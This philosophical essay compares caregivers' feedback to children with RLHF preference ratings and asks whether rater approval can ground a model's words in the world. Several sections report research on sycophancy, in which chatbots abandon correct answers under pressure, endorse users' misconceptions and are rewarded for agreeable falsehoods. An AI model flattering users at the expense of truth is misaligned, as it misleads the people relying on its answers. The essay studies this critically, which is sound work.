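# Caregiver feedback to children and human preference ratings of language models: which differences matter for grounding words in the world

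## Two kinds of feedback and the argument that links them

Children and language models both produce language that people then answer or judge. A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a large body of it. Companies that turn these models into chatbots usually train them further on people's judgements of their answers. Some critics argue that this further training teaches a model what people approve of but does nothing to connect its words with the things they seem to describe. But children also learn to talk among people who approve and disapprove of what they say, so how far the criticism applies depends on how similar the two kinds of feedback are.

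Two-year-olds often stretch a word beyond its usual range. One who sees a goat over a fence, for example, might say "doggie". The adult beside her might accept the word ("yes, look at him!"), correct it with a label ("that's a goat"), or add an explanation ("that's a goat, he's got horns"). In each case, the goat is there while the adult speaks. Chapman, in *Inappropriate Word Usage in Young Children*, studied the effects of much the same three kinds of reply on children's misapplied words.

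A rater's job is to judge a model's output. In one task, she sees a question about the fall of Constantinople in 1453 and two complete answers from the same model. Both read well, but they disagree about why the defence collapsed. She picks the second, perhaps after looking something up, and goes on to the next item. Neither she nor the model can go and see what happened. Her choice, along with many others, later helps to change the model.

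The adult's reply is an example of caregiver feedback, which is any response by a parent or other carer that depends on what the child has just said or done, from a smile to a correction. The rater's choice is a preference rating, a much narrower kind of feedback in which one person judges which of two finished responses from the model is better.

### What it takes for a word to be about something

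Grounding is what makes a word, or an internal state of a speaker or machine, be about something in the world and not only about other words. Writers usually introduce the idea with a thought experiment that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad published in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each unknown string of characters leads to a definition made up of more unknown strings. The learner could get very good at saying which strings go with which and still not know that one of them means "goat".

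*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies the puzzle to language models. A model represents each word or piece of a word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training adjusts the vectors until words that occur in similar contexts have vectors that are close together. These vectors seem to raise the same problem as the characters in the dictionary, since they are related only to one another.

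They also point out that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different things. A word can be linked to sensory images in the same mind, to other words, or to entries in a database. Two speakers can establish common ground, so that each knows what the other means. And a word can pick out a thing in the world, which is referential grounding. They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another and leave open how any of them connects to the world. It is also the kind that the critics say models lack. When a parent says "what?" and the child tries again, they are also establishing common ground, and it takes a further argument to show that this helps make the child's words refer.

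Coelho Mollo and Millière then set out two conditions for referential grounding, which they take from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state is about by its function. First, the state must carry information about some feature of the world, as smoke carries information about fire. This isn't sufficient, because every effect carries information about its cause, and smoke isn't about anything. Second, the state must have the function of carrying that information. It gets this function from its history, having arisen or survived through evolution or learning because carrying the information was useful. Hearts have the function of pumping blood for the same sort of reason, since hearts still exist because past hearts pumped blood.

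The second condition makes mistakes possible. A cell in the visual cortex whose job is to detect edges is wrong when certain optical illusions make it respond where there is no edge, whereas smoke can't be wrong about fire. The child's "doggie" is the same general sort of mistake. It is false of the goat, and it could not be false of the goat without being about the goat. Grounding is therefore different from accuracy, and a model that gets many facts wrong could still have words that refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress in a later blog post about their paper that a model could also meet both conditions without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

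If a state's history determines its function, then it matters what kind of feedback selected that state. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a strange consequence of this. If a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) happened by chance to match those of a fully trained model, it would produce the same output, word for word. On their view, though, its words would refer to nothing, because no learning had given its states a function. A trained model needs a world-involving function, which is a job acquired through selection or learning whose success depends on how the world is. They think feedback from raters can supply one. Not everyone accepts the theory behind this, and some philosophers think grounding begins well before language, in an animal's interactions with its surroundings.

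### The objection and the reply

According to the approval-versus-truth objection, feedback from raters can tie a model's words only to human approval. Cojocariu (2023) gives a careful version in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, granting that raters care about facts but arguing that they express this concern by judging a piece of text, and that the model receives a number that makes similar text more or less likely. On this view, the rater is connected with the world, and the model is connected at best indirectly, through the rater.

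The tu quoque ("you too") reply is that children also learn to speak from people who approve and disapprove, yet nobody concludes that a child's word "goat" is about her mother's approval. If the objection worked against models, it would also work against children, so it must be flawed.

Anyone who wants to keep the objection has to find a deciding difference between the two cases. They differ in many ways, but a difference is decisive only if adding it to the objection makes the objection count against models and not against children, for a reason that has to do with grounding. Finding out whether such a difference exists requires looking at how each kind of feedback works.

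### How preference ratings change a model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a game, the rules determine the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that good chatbot behaviour is hard to write as a formula, and that a system trained on a bad formula can collect reward without doing what anyone wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with a second program that learns from people's choices how to score behaviour. Paul Christiano and colleagues worked out how to learn rewards from preferences in 2017, and by 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI were using the method to make language models follow instructions.

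The process starts with pretraining, which involves no raters. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually comes next a little more probable. The developers usually then train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of, say, continuing with more questions.

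Next the developers collect prompts and have the model produce two or more responses to each, which raters compare. The responses differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a 2026 course on post-training, shows how much the form of the comparison varies. Some forms let the rater call a tie. An early one for Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to choose. Most developers then discard how strongly the rater preferred a response and keep only which one won. Raters also work from written instructions. Those that OpenAI released in 2022 ran to several pages on how to rank answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. A rating is therefore supposed to reflect more than what the rater likes, though written instructions don't guarantee that raters can judge truth well.

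The developers use these choices to train the reward model, a separate program that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. They adjust the program until the responses that raters chose tend to score higher than the rejected ones. It can then score responses that no person has read.

In the final step, optimisation, the language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour. Without such a restraint, it could drift into text that the reward model scores highly but the raters would dislike.

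The raters take no part in this last stage. A reward model trained on their choices provides the rewards instead. For a child, the equivalent would be a mother who responded to several thousand remarks and then left a device to respond to the rest by guessing what she would have said.

A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model. It uses the same pairs of responses to adjust the language model directly, raising the probability of the response the rater preferred and lowering that of the other, again with a restraint on how far the model moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière use it in their simplest example, in which judges rank answers only by truthfulness. The difference between the two methods matters little for the argument about grounding, because in both the human contribution is a choice between finished texts.

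Ratings are now only one part of post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes three sources of reward: human preferences, other language models that judge in place of people, and automatic checks for tasks with a known correct answer. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method also uses a written list of principles, and *The Polite Liar* (2025) notes that truthfulness is among them. According to Lambert, developers use preferences where there is no right answer, such as when choosing the better of two poems about a goldfish. They use checks for a sum, a computer program that has to pass a test, or an instruction such as writing only in lower case. The essay on Constantinople fits neither case neatly, because it can be right or wrong but no single answer key covers everything in it. As it stands, the objection is to the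 ratings, so rewards from automatic checks need separate treatment.

### What caregivers do when a child speaks

Parents respond to children in varied ways instead of comparing two finished sentences and picking one, and much of what they do doesn't look like approval or disapproval.

The most minimal feedback is an acknowledgement, such as "okay" or "yeah", which tells the child that she has been understood. A parent can also acknowledge the child by repeating part of what she said. A clarification request signals the opposite. In *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, Fourtassi (2026) gives an example in which a child says "Need some milk", the caregiver says "Hm?", and the child says "I need some milk". The "Hm?" gives no hint of what was wrong. In *Conversational Repair and the Acquisition of Language*, Clark (2020) separates open prompts like "What?" from restricted ones like "You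 hid what?", which narrows the problem to one word. In *Communicative Feedback in language acquisition*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2023) treat all such replies as signals that communication has worked or failed, and argue that children can use them to improve their language. These signals show whether the parent understood the child, which a parent can do even when the child's sentence is false.

In a reformulation, the adult repeats the child's meaning in the correct form. For example, the child says "daddy house" and the mother says "Daddy's house". Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two French, and found that adults reformulated sentences with errors significantly more often than they repeated correct ones. They argue that reformulations should help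 because the child has two forms for one meaning, her own and the adult's, and her error is where the two differ.

Correction is more direct. When a child says "orange" and the mother answers "That's an apple", she is correcting the child's word for the thing, not the child's grammar. The example comes from *Feedback to first language learners* (Demetras, Post and Snow, 1986), a study of four mothers recorded at home with their two-year-olds. Almost all the explicit approvals and corrections concerned the meaning or truth of what the child had said. The one exception was praise for saying "please". Four middle-class families are a very small sample, but the finding agrees with a well-known earlier study by Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon.

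Caregivers also respond by doing what the child asks. In one example from Demetras and colleagues, a child says "put that there" and the mother replies "Okay, here's one for you". They class this as a "move-on", a reply that continues the conversation without questioning or repeating anything, and it was the most common type of reply in all four families. They reason that small children talk to have an effect on people, so a child will take anything that delays the effect as failure and a smooth continuation as success. Complying with a request also has a result that isn't a matter of opinion, since the object either is where the child wanted it or isn't.

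The last kind of feedback is affect, such as warmth, delight or a flat voice. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, contrast a reply like "that's amazing!" with a neutral one. Of the kinds listed, affect is closest to the bare approval the objection describes, and it is often unclear what the adult is approving of. "Good!" may be praise for the child's word or for the child's tower of bricks, which is why Demetras and colleagues did not count praise for a child's behaviour as feedback on speech. Liu and colleagues add two subtler signals, whether the adult stays on the child's topic and whether she reuses the child's sentence pattern ("I eat", "Mommy eats too"). They also point out that gaze, gesture, tone of voice and facial expression carry feedback that a written transcript misses.

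Five differences between these replies and a preference rating look as if they might bear on grounding:

| | Caregiver and child | Rater and model |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Replies all through the day, few of them explicit corrections | A limited stock of comparisons, which a reward model extends to new responses |
| Timing | Mostly in the next turn of the conversation | After the responses are complete, with the change to the model later still |
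| Richness | Words, repaired sentences, actions, tone, face | Usually just which of two responses is better |
| The learner's view of the situation | The child can often see the thing and the adult together | The model has the prompt and its own response |
| Evaluator access (how far the person giving feedback can find out what is true) | The adult can often look | The rater has what she knows and what she can look up |

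## The case that raters teach approval and not truth

According to the approval-versus-truth objection, training strengthens whatever gets a high rating, and a rating depends on how good an impression the answer makes on the rater. A false answer that impresses the rater is therefore rewarded as much as a true one, so training selects for making a good impression. Critics can then use a principle of Coelho Mollo and Millière against them. If a state gets its function from the history that selected it, the function of the states that RLHF selects is to track what impresses people, rather than goats or the fall of Constantinople.

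The claim about training is the best supported part of this case. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that the optimisation in RLHF relies only on the reward model. RLHF's optimisation methods come from control theory, where engineers can usually define success, for example as using the least energy, but people's preferences don't provide such a fixed target.

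Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make this argument mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider an idealised form of training that maximises reward while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. For each prompt, this training multiplies the probability of every possible response by e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly reward changes the probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to one. A response's truth therefore affects this change only through the reward. Suppose that half of a model's responses to a false claim agree with it and half correct it, and that β is 1. The share that agree rises to about 73% if agreeing earns one point and correcting earns none, and falls to about 27% if the rewards are swapped.

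Ratings also depend on impressions, since a rater can only judge an answer by how it seems to her. Her impression may depend on the facts, if she knows the subject or looks it up. But a false answer can also convince her, and the model then gets the full reward. This makes the model different from the animals for which philosophers developed teleosemantics. Cojocariu uses the standard example of a frog that catches flies. If the frog snaps at a pellet instead, it gets no food, however much the pellet looked like a fly.

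The weak point in this case is the step from the fact that successful answers made a good impression on raters to the conclusion that training selects for approval and not truth. Every heart that pumped blood also made a thumping noise, but the noise doesn't explain why hearts exist. Similarly, it matters why the successful answers made a good impression. If they did so largely because they were true and the raters could tell, then truth helps explain why the model's internal states behind those answers persisted. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this view, arguing that when developers train a chatbot to be accurate, the states that help it give true answers persist because they carry information that matters to success. A critic has to reply that ratings depend on the truth too little, or in the wrong way.

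### A borrowed connection with the world

Cojocariu, a philosophy student at the University of Bucharest, thinks RLHF connects a model to the world in the wrong way. In a paper published in May 2026, in a journal volume dated 2023, he accepts that training selects some states over others, but objects that the model "borrows its world-connection" from the raters. A frog's states carry information about flies, and the same frog eats or starves. In RLHF, the selection acts on the model, but it is the raters who are in contact with the world.

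He describes three mismatches between the frog and the model. Selection acts on the frog through its surroundings, but on the model through text. The frog's own life sets its standard of success, whereas raters set the model's. The frog's states help it survive, while the model's states help it produce suitable language. He likens children to the frog, saying that when a child learns the word "hot", the pressure comes from the burn.

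To illustrate the problem, Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon means a lethal vacuum, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. He says that the model's associations would begin to change only when the settlers' own writing entered the training data. But ratings could change those associations too. The settlers would presumably rate that suggestion poorly because of the conditions on Mars. Their ratings would then link the model to Mars, although the link would run through people, as he says.

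His comparison with a map drawn from other maps has a similar difficulty. A faithful copy of a map of Crete is still a map of Crete, even if the mapmaker never went there. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books, instruments and other people. They concede that a model depends entirely on such indirect links, which is a substantial difference from the biological case. Cojocariu considers this difference decisive because he thinks grounding begins with an organism's own encounters, before it has any language. Someone who doesn't share that view can agree that the model's link with the world is indirect without agreeing that it stops at the raters' approval.

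Other critics reach his conclusion with an argument that has little to do with raters. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a speaker's intentions help to determine what her words mean. In their example, Sita mistakes a sports bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else assumes she means the sports bat, but what she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. They argue that a model has no such intentions, so nothing settles what its "bat" means. Readers give the output an "ersatz meaning" by treating it as if a competent speaker had produced it, much as they might read a sentence into an ant's trail in the sand.

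On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, a rater who marks an answer as true is judging a claim that she has read into it. Their argument would hold even if every rater were infallible. They mention human feedback only in passing and describe training throughout as learning to predict tokens. That fits pretraining better than RLHF, which scores whole responses and has no correct next token. The tu quoque reply doesn't refute their argument, because a child can have the intentions they require without being able to describe them. The argument depends on those intentions, so it also gives no support to the idea that approval is what goes wrong.

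### What a rating is for

How well "approval" describes a rating depends on the rater's job. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers give raters, often without saying which one they mean.

- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time for. The OpenAI researchers who trained a model to follow instructions in 2022 wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They also tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.
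- **Evidence.** Ratings are evidence about something independent of the designers, such as whether an answer is true or what a community finds offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work here, because the company mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.
- **Authority.** Raters settle the matter, like a small legislature, because they represent the public.

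The objection is strongest where raters have the authority to set the standard. If a representative group decides whether a chatbot should take a stance on a divisive political question, a model that learns from their decision learns what people approve of, as the objection says. The objection is weakest where ratings are evidence of a fact, as in Coyne's example of whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine. A rater who approves the wrong dose is mistaken about the medicine. Where raters act as an extension of the designers, the objection's strength depends on what the designers want. If they want a cheerful tone, their taste is the standard, but if they want true answers, the raters must also try to judge what is true.

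Actual ratings often mix these roles. Coyne argues that OpenAI's instruction to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers leaves a rater unsure whether to follow company policy, her own view or the community's. He leaves open whether this confusion partly explains sycophancy, and he recommends collecting a separate rating for each quality. When a rater makes a single choice between two responses, that choice combines her views of the dose and the tone.

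On the teleosemantic view, a state's function depends on what actually selected it, not on what the designers intended. If raters were supposed to judge truth but responded only to charm, their ratings would select for charm. Calling the ratings evidence of truth therefore doesn't answer the objection, which depends on how closely real ratings follow the truth.

### How far ratings depart from the truth

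Most of the evidence comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear at the cost of accuracy. The best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found it in five chatbots. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer.

They then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of responses that raters had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness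 also made a response more likely to be chosen.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to score responses to 266 common misconceptions. A response that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, because each agreeing response was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. Even so, the result for bare corrections is what we would expect if raters teach approval and not truth.

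The misconceptions were all false, but in the 15,000 pairs of existing ratings, Sharma and colleagues did not separate agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones. A good adviser should agree with true claims. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) does separate the two. The group, at Meta, used a language model to grade how strongly each response endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The group applied it to three collections of ratings. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection, paid raters judged responses as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries.

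The table gives the "agreeability gap", which is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
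| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three collections, raters favoured agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when it was contested, so their choices depended partly on the facts. The results for invalid moral claims were much less consistent. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this difference may come from who the raters were and the task they were given, which fits Coyne's argument. They also point out a risk that supports the objection. If most claims in a collection are valid, a model can learn to agree in general even when raters rewarded agreement for good reasons, because the reward doesn't include those reasons.

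It is less clear that ratings are the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy gave up a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice. After training on example responses but before training on preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after the preference stage. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, the largest rise in echoing opinions came in a later stage that used automatic checks.

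Ratings may still be partly responsible for sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred responses scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also note that larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example responses. But a chatbot's sycophancy is weaker evidence about what ratings teach than critics often assume, because a model can learn it by imitating text.

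### A biased signal

A preference for agreeable answers shows that ratings are biased, but biased ratings can still contain information about truth. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high still gives higher readings for heavier weights. The mathematics of Shapira and colleagues also shows how ratings could reduce sycophancy. Training strengthens any feature that goes with higher reward, so sycophancy falls if raters reliably reward corrections. In their experiments, the difference in reward between agreeing and correcting predicted whether a model would become more or less sycophantic.

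The bias towards sycophancy can still be large on hard misconceptions. In another test, Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 responses to each misconception. This reduced sycophancy overall, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the chosen responses were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the scorer always favoured the truth.

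Another problem with saying that a model's states track approval is that approval is the same whatever the subject. Information about approval in general wouldn't help a model answer a question about Constantinople differently from one about goats. To score well on both, it needs states that differ with the subject. A critic could reply that these states track what raters believe about each subject. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for something like this when they suggest that a model may track features of the world that matter for reward but don't match human concepts.

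This version of the objection is more plausible, but it is a weaker claim. The model's words would be about something in the world, namely people's beliefs, whereas the strings in the Chinese dictionary lead only to other strings. Where raters are right about Constantinople, a state that tracks their beliefs also carries information about Constantinople. Tracking raters' beliefs differs from tracking the facts only where raters are wrong, so the strength of the objection depends on how often they are wrong and whether anything in the training corrects their errors.

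## The case that children are in the same position

Parents can be wrong about the world, just as raters can, and a child who repeats her father's mistake will usually please him. The tu quoque reply builds on this likeness. It has four steps:

1. The objection assumes that words learned from approval are tied only to approval.
2. Approval shapes children's words.
3. Children's words are about the world.
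4. So the assumption is false.

These steps are a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published the reply in quite this form. The assumption is a general claim about learning, so the reply can refute it with a single counterexample, a kind of learner that doesn't fit.

The reply does not show that models' words are grounded. Even if children show that learning from approval doesn't prevent grounding, models could lack grounding for some other reason, such as having no intentions. Similarly, dolphins show that living in the sea doesn't prevent an animal from being a mammal, but sharks still aren't mammals.

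The argument also depends heavily on what "learned from approval" means. If it means learned from approval alone, children are no counterexample, because they also learn in other ways. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) mentions prediction, correction and finding out whether other people have understood. But then the assumption doesn't cover models either, because pretraining involves no approval. If it means learned partly from approval, the assumption covers both children and models, but few critics would want to defend it, because a single "well done" would then be enough to leave a word ungrounded.

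Critics need something in between, and they usually appeal to what else connects the learner with the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) says that truths about the world reach a model only through the people who supply its text and ratings. Because people can easily distort those truths, it argues, nothing guarantees that the model's states represent the world. But words can be connected to the world without such a guarantee. Adults could also mislead a child about dinosaurs, and she would have no way to check, yet her word "dinosaur" would still be about dinosaurs. The critics' better point is that a child also has eyes and hands, which models lack, but that difference has little to do with approval.

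### Whether approval shapes children's words

Linguists have argued about the second step for more than half a century. After Noam Chomsky attacked behaviourism in 1959, many held that feedback plays little or no part in learning a language, because children rely on an inborn capacity for language. If that were true of learning words, we could learn nothing from children about learners that depend on approval.

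In *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) take the other side. They count even an adult's nod or smile as evidence to a child that she has said something right. They also cite experiments by Frinsel and colleagues in which people learning an artificial language needed feedback to master patterns like the difference between "Mary gave the book to John" and "Mary gave John the book".

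Their argument is closer to the tu quoque reply than any other published argument. They treat a pretrained model as an idealised learner that picks up language from statistical patterns alone, and RLHF as "idealized language feedback". They reason that if RLHF makes such a learner's language more like ours, feedback may do something similar for children.

To find out, they compared two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, one without RLHF and one with it. The models had to continue fragments such as "The dog who ate the cakes" with "is" or "are". People often get this kind of sentence wrong, because the plural "cakes" comes between the singular "dog" and its verb. The model without RLHF had trouble with different sentences than people did, and its accuracy across the types of sentence was essentially unrelated to theirs (a correlation of −0.04).

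In *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (2024), the same three researchers, Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, had also tested an original, an instruction-tuned and an RLHF-trained version of GPT-3 on verb agreement, the acceptability of sentences and knowledge of everyday events. They found that the RLHF version was significantly more human-like, even in its errors.

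This evidence about children is indirect, and much of it concerns grammar. But the reply depends only on the claim that approval and correction influence which words children use for which things, as when a mother answers "orange" with "That's an apple."

The results provide little evidence about reference, however. A model that picks up people's mistakes has moved closer to people, not to the facts, and a critic could cite this in support of the objection. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues describe the effect of feedback as bringing a learner into line with what a language community expects. But children go through the same process and their words still refer to things, so conforming to other speakers is compatible with referring to the world.

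### How to test a difference

A critic can defend the assumption by adding a condition that models meet and children don't, but the condition must identify a difference that matters for grounding. For example, "if the learner is not human" separates models from children but gives no reason why being human should matter.

We can test whether a difference matters for grounding by adding it to the assumption and then imagining the child's situation changed in only that respect. If her words would obviously still be about the world, the difference fails the test.

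Children receive approval as smiles, while models receive it as numbers, but this difference doesn't support the objection. To support it, we would have to assume that words learned from approval are tied only to approval if the approval comes as a number. If a mother held up a card with a score out of ten instead of smiling, but was otherwise normal, her daughter would still be talking about goats when she said "goat".

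A more promising candidate is whether the person who approves can find out if a statement is true. The mother can look over the fence at the goat, but the rater can't observe Constantinople in 1453. Parents' approval does largely follow the truth of what their children say. This difference bears on grounding because someone's approval can't depend on facts she has no direct or indirect access to, and so can't supply a world-involving function.

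Suppose a girl's parents hear her only over an intercom and praise whatever sounds fluent. Their praise would no longer help connect "goat" with goats, but she could still see goats herself, so her word might refer to them anyway. Raters also have some access to the things a model describes, since they can look things up and may know the subject well. This candidate might pass the test, but it would need an account of how much access the person giving feedback must have, and of what happens when the learner has some of her own.

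### Judges who rank by accuracy

Even if every candidate failed, the reply would only remove an obstacle. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further in what they call the argument from post-training, which claims that ratings can help ground a model's words.

They start by conceding that a language model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and that success at this task depends only on text. But a system can do one thing by doing another, as a heart pumps blood by contracting. They call the immediate task the model's proximate function, and whatever training selects it to achieve through that task its ultimate function. The ultimate function can involve the world even if the proximate function doesn't.

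Their toy example starts with a model that has been pretrained and has learned to follow instructions, but has not yet been trained specifically to be accurate. Judges compare pairs of its responses and rank them only by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to fit these rankings.

Suppose raters compare two equally fluent answers to the question of when Constantinople fell, one giving 1453 and the other 1435. Over many such pairs, the preferred answers are the true ones, and fluency gives no advantage because the rejected answers are fluent too. An internal state that helps the model get dates right will therefore tend to survive training because it carries information about those dates. On the teleosemantic view, carrying that information is now its function.

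The model may still get some dates wrong. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this doesn't remove the function, because a function depends on why a state was selected, not on how reliably it performs. They point out that an animal does better to flee from many harmless things than to miss one predator, so its alarms can be about predators even if most of them are false. Similarly, a model that sometimes invents facts can have states whose function is to track facts, and an invented date is a failure to perform that function.

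They limit the argument to subjects on which the ratings stressed accuracy, so rating a model's medical answers for truth wouldn't by itself ground what it writes about goats. But they think other standards can also involve the world. Instructions for changing a tyre, for example, are helpful only if they get the tyre changed.

In a variant of their case of parameters that match by chance, the copy has been through pretraining but not through ratings. Any states that are grounded in the original because of ratings would be ungrounded in the copy. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that such a marginal stage of training could hardly make that difference.

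Williams (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, but from another theory, on which a state can represent something by sharing its structure, as a map does. A rat's brain contains "place cells", each active in a particular location, and the cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. The rat may use this pattern to plan a short route. In some language models, the vectors for colour words also form a pattern that roughly matches the similarities between the colours.

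Williams warns that such matches are easy to find, and that one might be a coincidence or reflect only how people use colour words. A match helps to ground a state only if the system uses the match and its success at some task depends on doing so. It is hard to find a task that isn't only about text for a model that handles nothing else. Williams suggests that RLHF can provide one, because people choose answers based on what the answers mean.

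### Judges who rank by apparent accuracy

The toy example assumes that judges rank by accuracy, but real judges can only rank by what seems accurate to them. The argument therefore needs to hold for that kind of ranking too.

Suppose each pair contains one true and one false response, and judges pick the true one 80% of the time. A model that always gave the true response would win 80% of its comparisons, while one that always gave the response the judges believed would win all of them. Training reinforces whatever wins, so it seems to favour matching the judges' beliefs.

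But a model can only track mistakes that it can predict. If one judge misreads a date and another is tired, the model can't predict from the question which response they will wrongly prefer. Its best strategy is then to tell the truth, which can win at most 80% of the time, and training selects states that carry information about the facts, as in the toy example. If most of the judges share a misconception, however, the model can learn it and do better by repeating it. The argument therefore holds for haphazard errors, but not on subjects where judges share the same errors. Sharma and colleagues used common misconceptions, which are shared errors, in their tests of sycophancy.

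A critic can also argue that even where the judges are right, the model's states represent only what seems true to them. Philosophers discuss a similar problem about toads, which snap at small, dark, moving things. Evolution favoured the perceptual states behind this behaviour because toads that had them caught more flies. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) defends the view that AI systems can represent things, but it takes the toad's states to represent small, dark, moving objects. By the same reasoning, the states behind a model's true answers might represent only what makes an answer look true.

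*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that a pretrained model's states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs instead of the world. It adds that a model may not need states directed at the world to understand things.

A possible defence comes from the alarm calls of monkeys. When they hear one call, they run up trees, which protects them from leopards. When they hear another, they look up for eagles. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter by the philosopher David Papineau, holds that the hearers' behaviour determines what a call represents. The leopard call is true when running up a tree would help the hearer survive. It therefore means that there is a leopard, not that something looks like one, because climbing a tree to escape a leopard-shaped shadow doesn't help the hearer survive.

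Whether this helps the model depends on who counts as the hearer. A patient who takes a dose recommended by a chatbot needs it to be right, however convincing it sounds. The rater doesn't take the medicine. She picks a response, and the model is rewarded for it even if the dose is wrong. The monkeys' case therefore supports Coelho Mollo and Millière only to the extent that the consequences of acting on an answer affect training.

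A weaker defence doesn't need a hearer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes that models may well represent whether sentences are true, because tracking truth is useful in so many contexts. This could apply even to a model trained purely to please, since pleasing well-informed people requires knowing which falsehoods they could catch. But this is a hypothesis about what training produces, and testing it requires looking inside models.

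The critic's point that raters reward what seems true to them also applies to parents. A father who mistakes hares for rabbits will approve when his son points at a hare and says "rabbit", but nobody concludes that the boy's word is about his father's beliefs. Rewarding apparent accuracy is therefore not a deciding difference on its own. The critic would have to add that parents make fewer mistakes, or that the boy can learn about hares independently of his father.

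### Words for things the speaker has never met

That last possibility brings us back to Cojocariu's complaint that models borrow their connection with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière add enriched uranium to their examples of quarks and ancient cities. Most people have never been near any, but when they talk about it they are referring to uranium, not to the teachers and newspapers they heard of it from. We also learn words like "democracy" and "university" largely from other people. On their account, a model is one more link in this chain of testimony.

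They also distinguish two ways a word can depend on people. Words in an ant's trail mean something only because someone reads a meaning into them. A schoolchild's word "uranium" needed other people to gain its reference, but it now refers to uranium whether or not anyone interprets her. They say the model's word depends on people in the same way as the schoolchild's.

The example shows how a model's states could carry information about uranium, but not that training selected the states for carrying it. The argument from post-training is therefore also needed.

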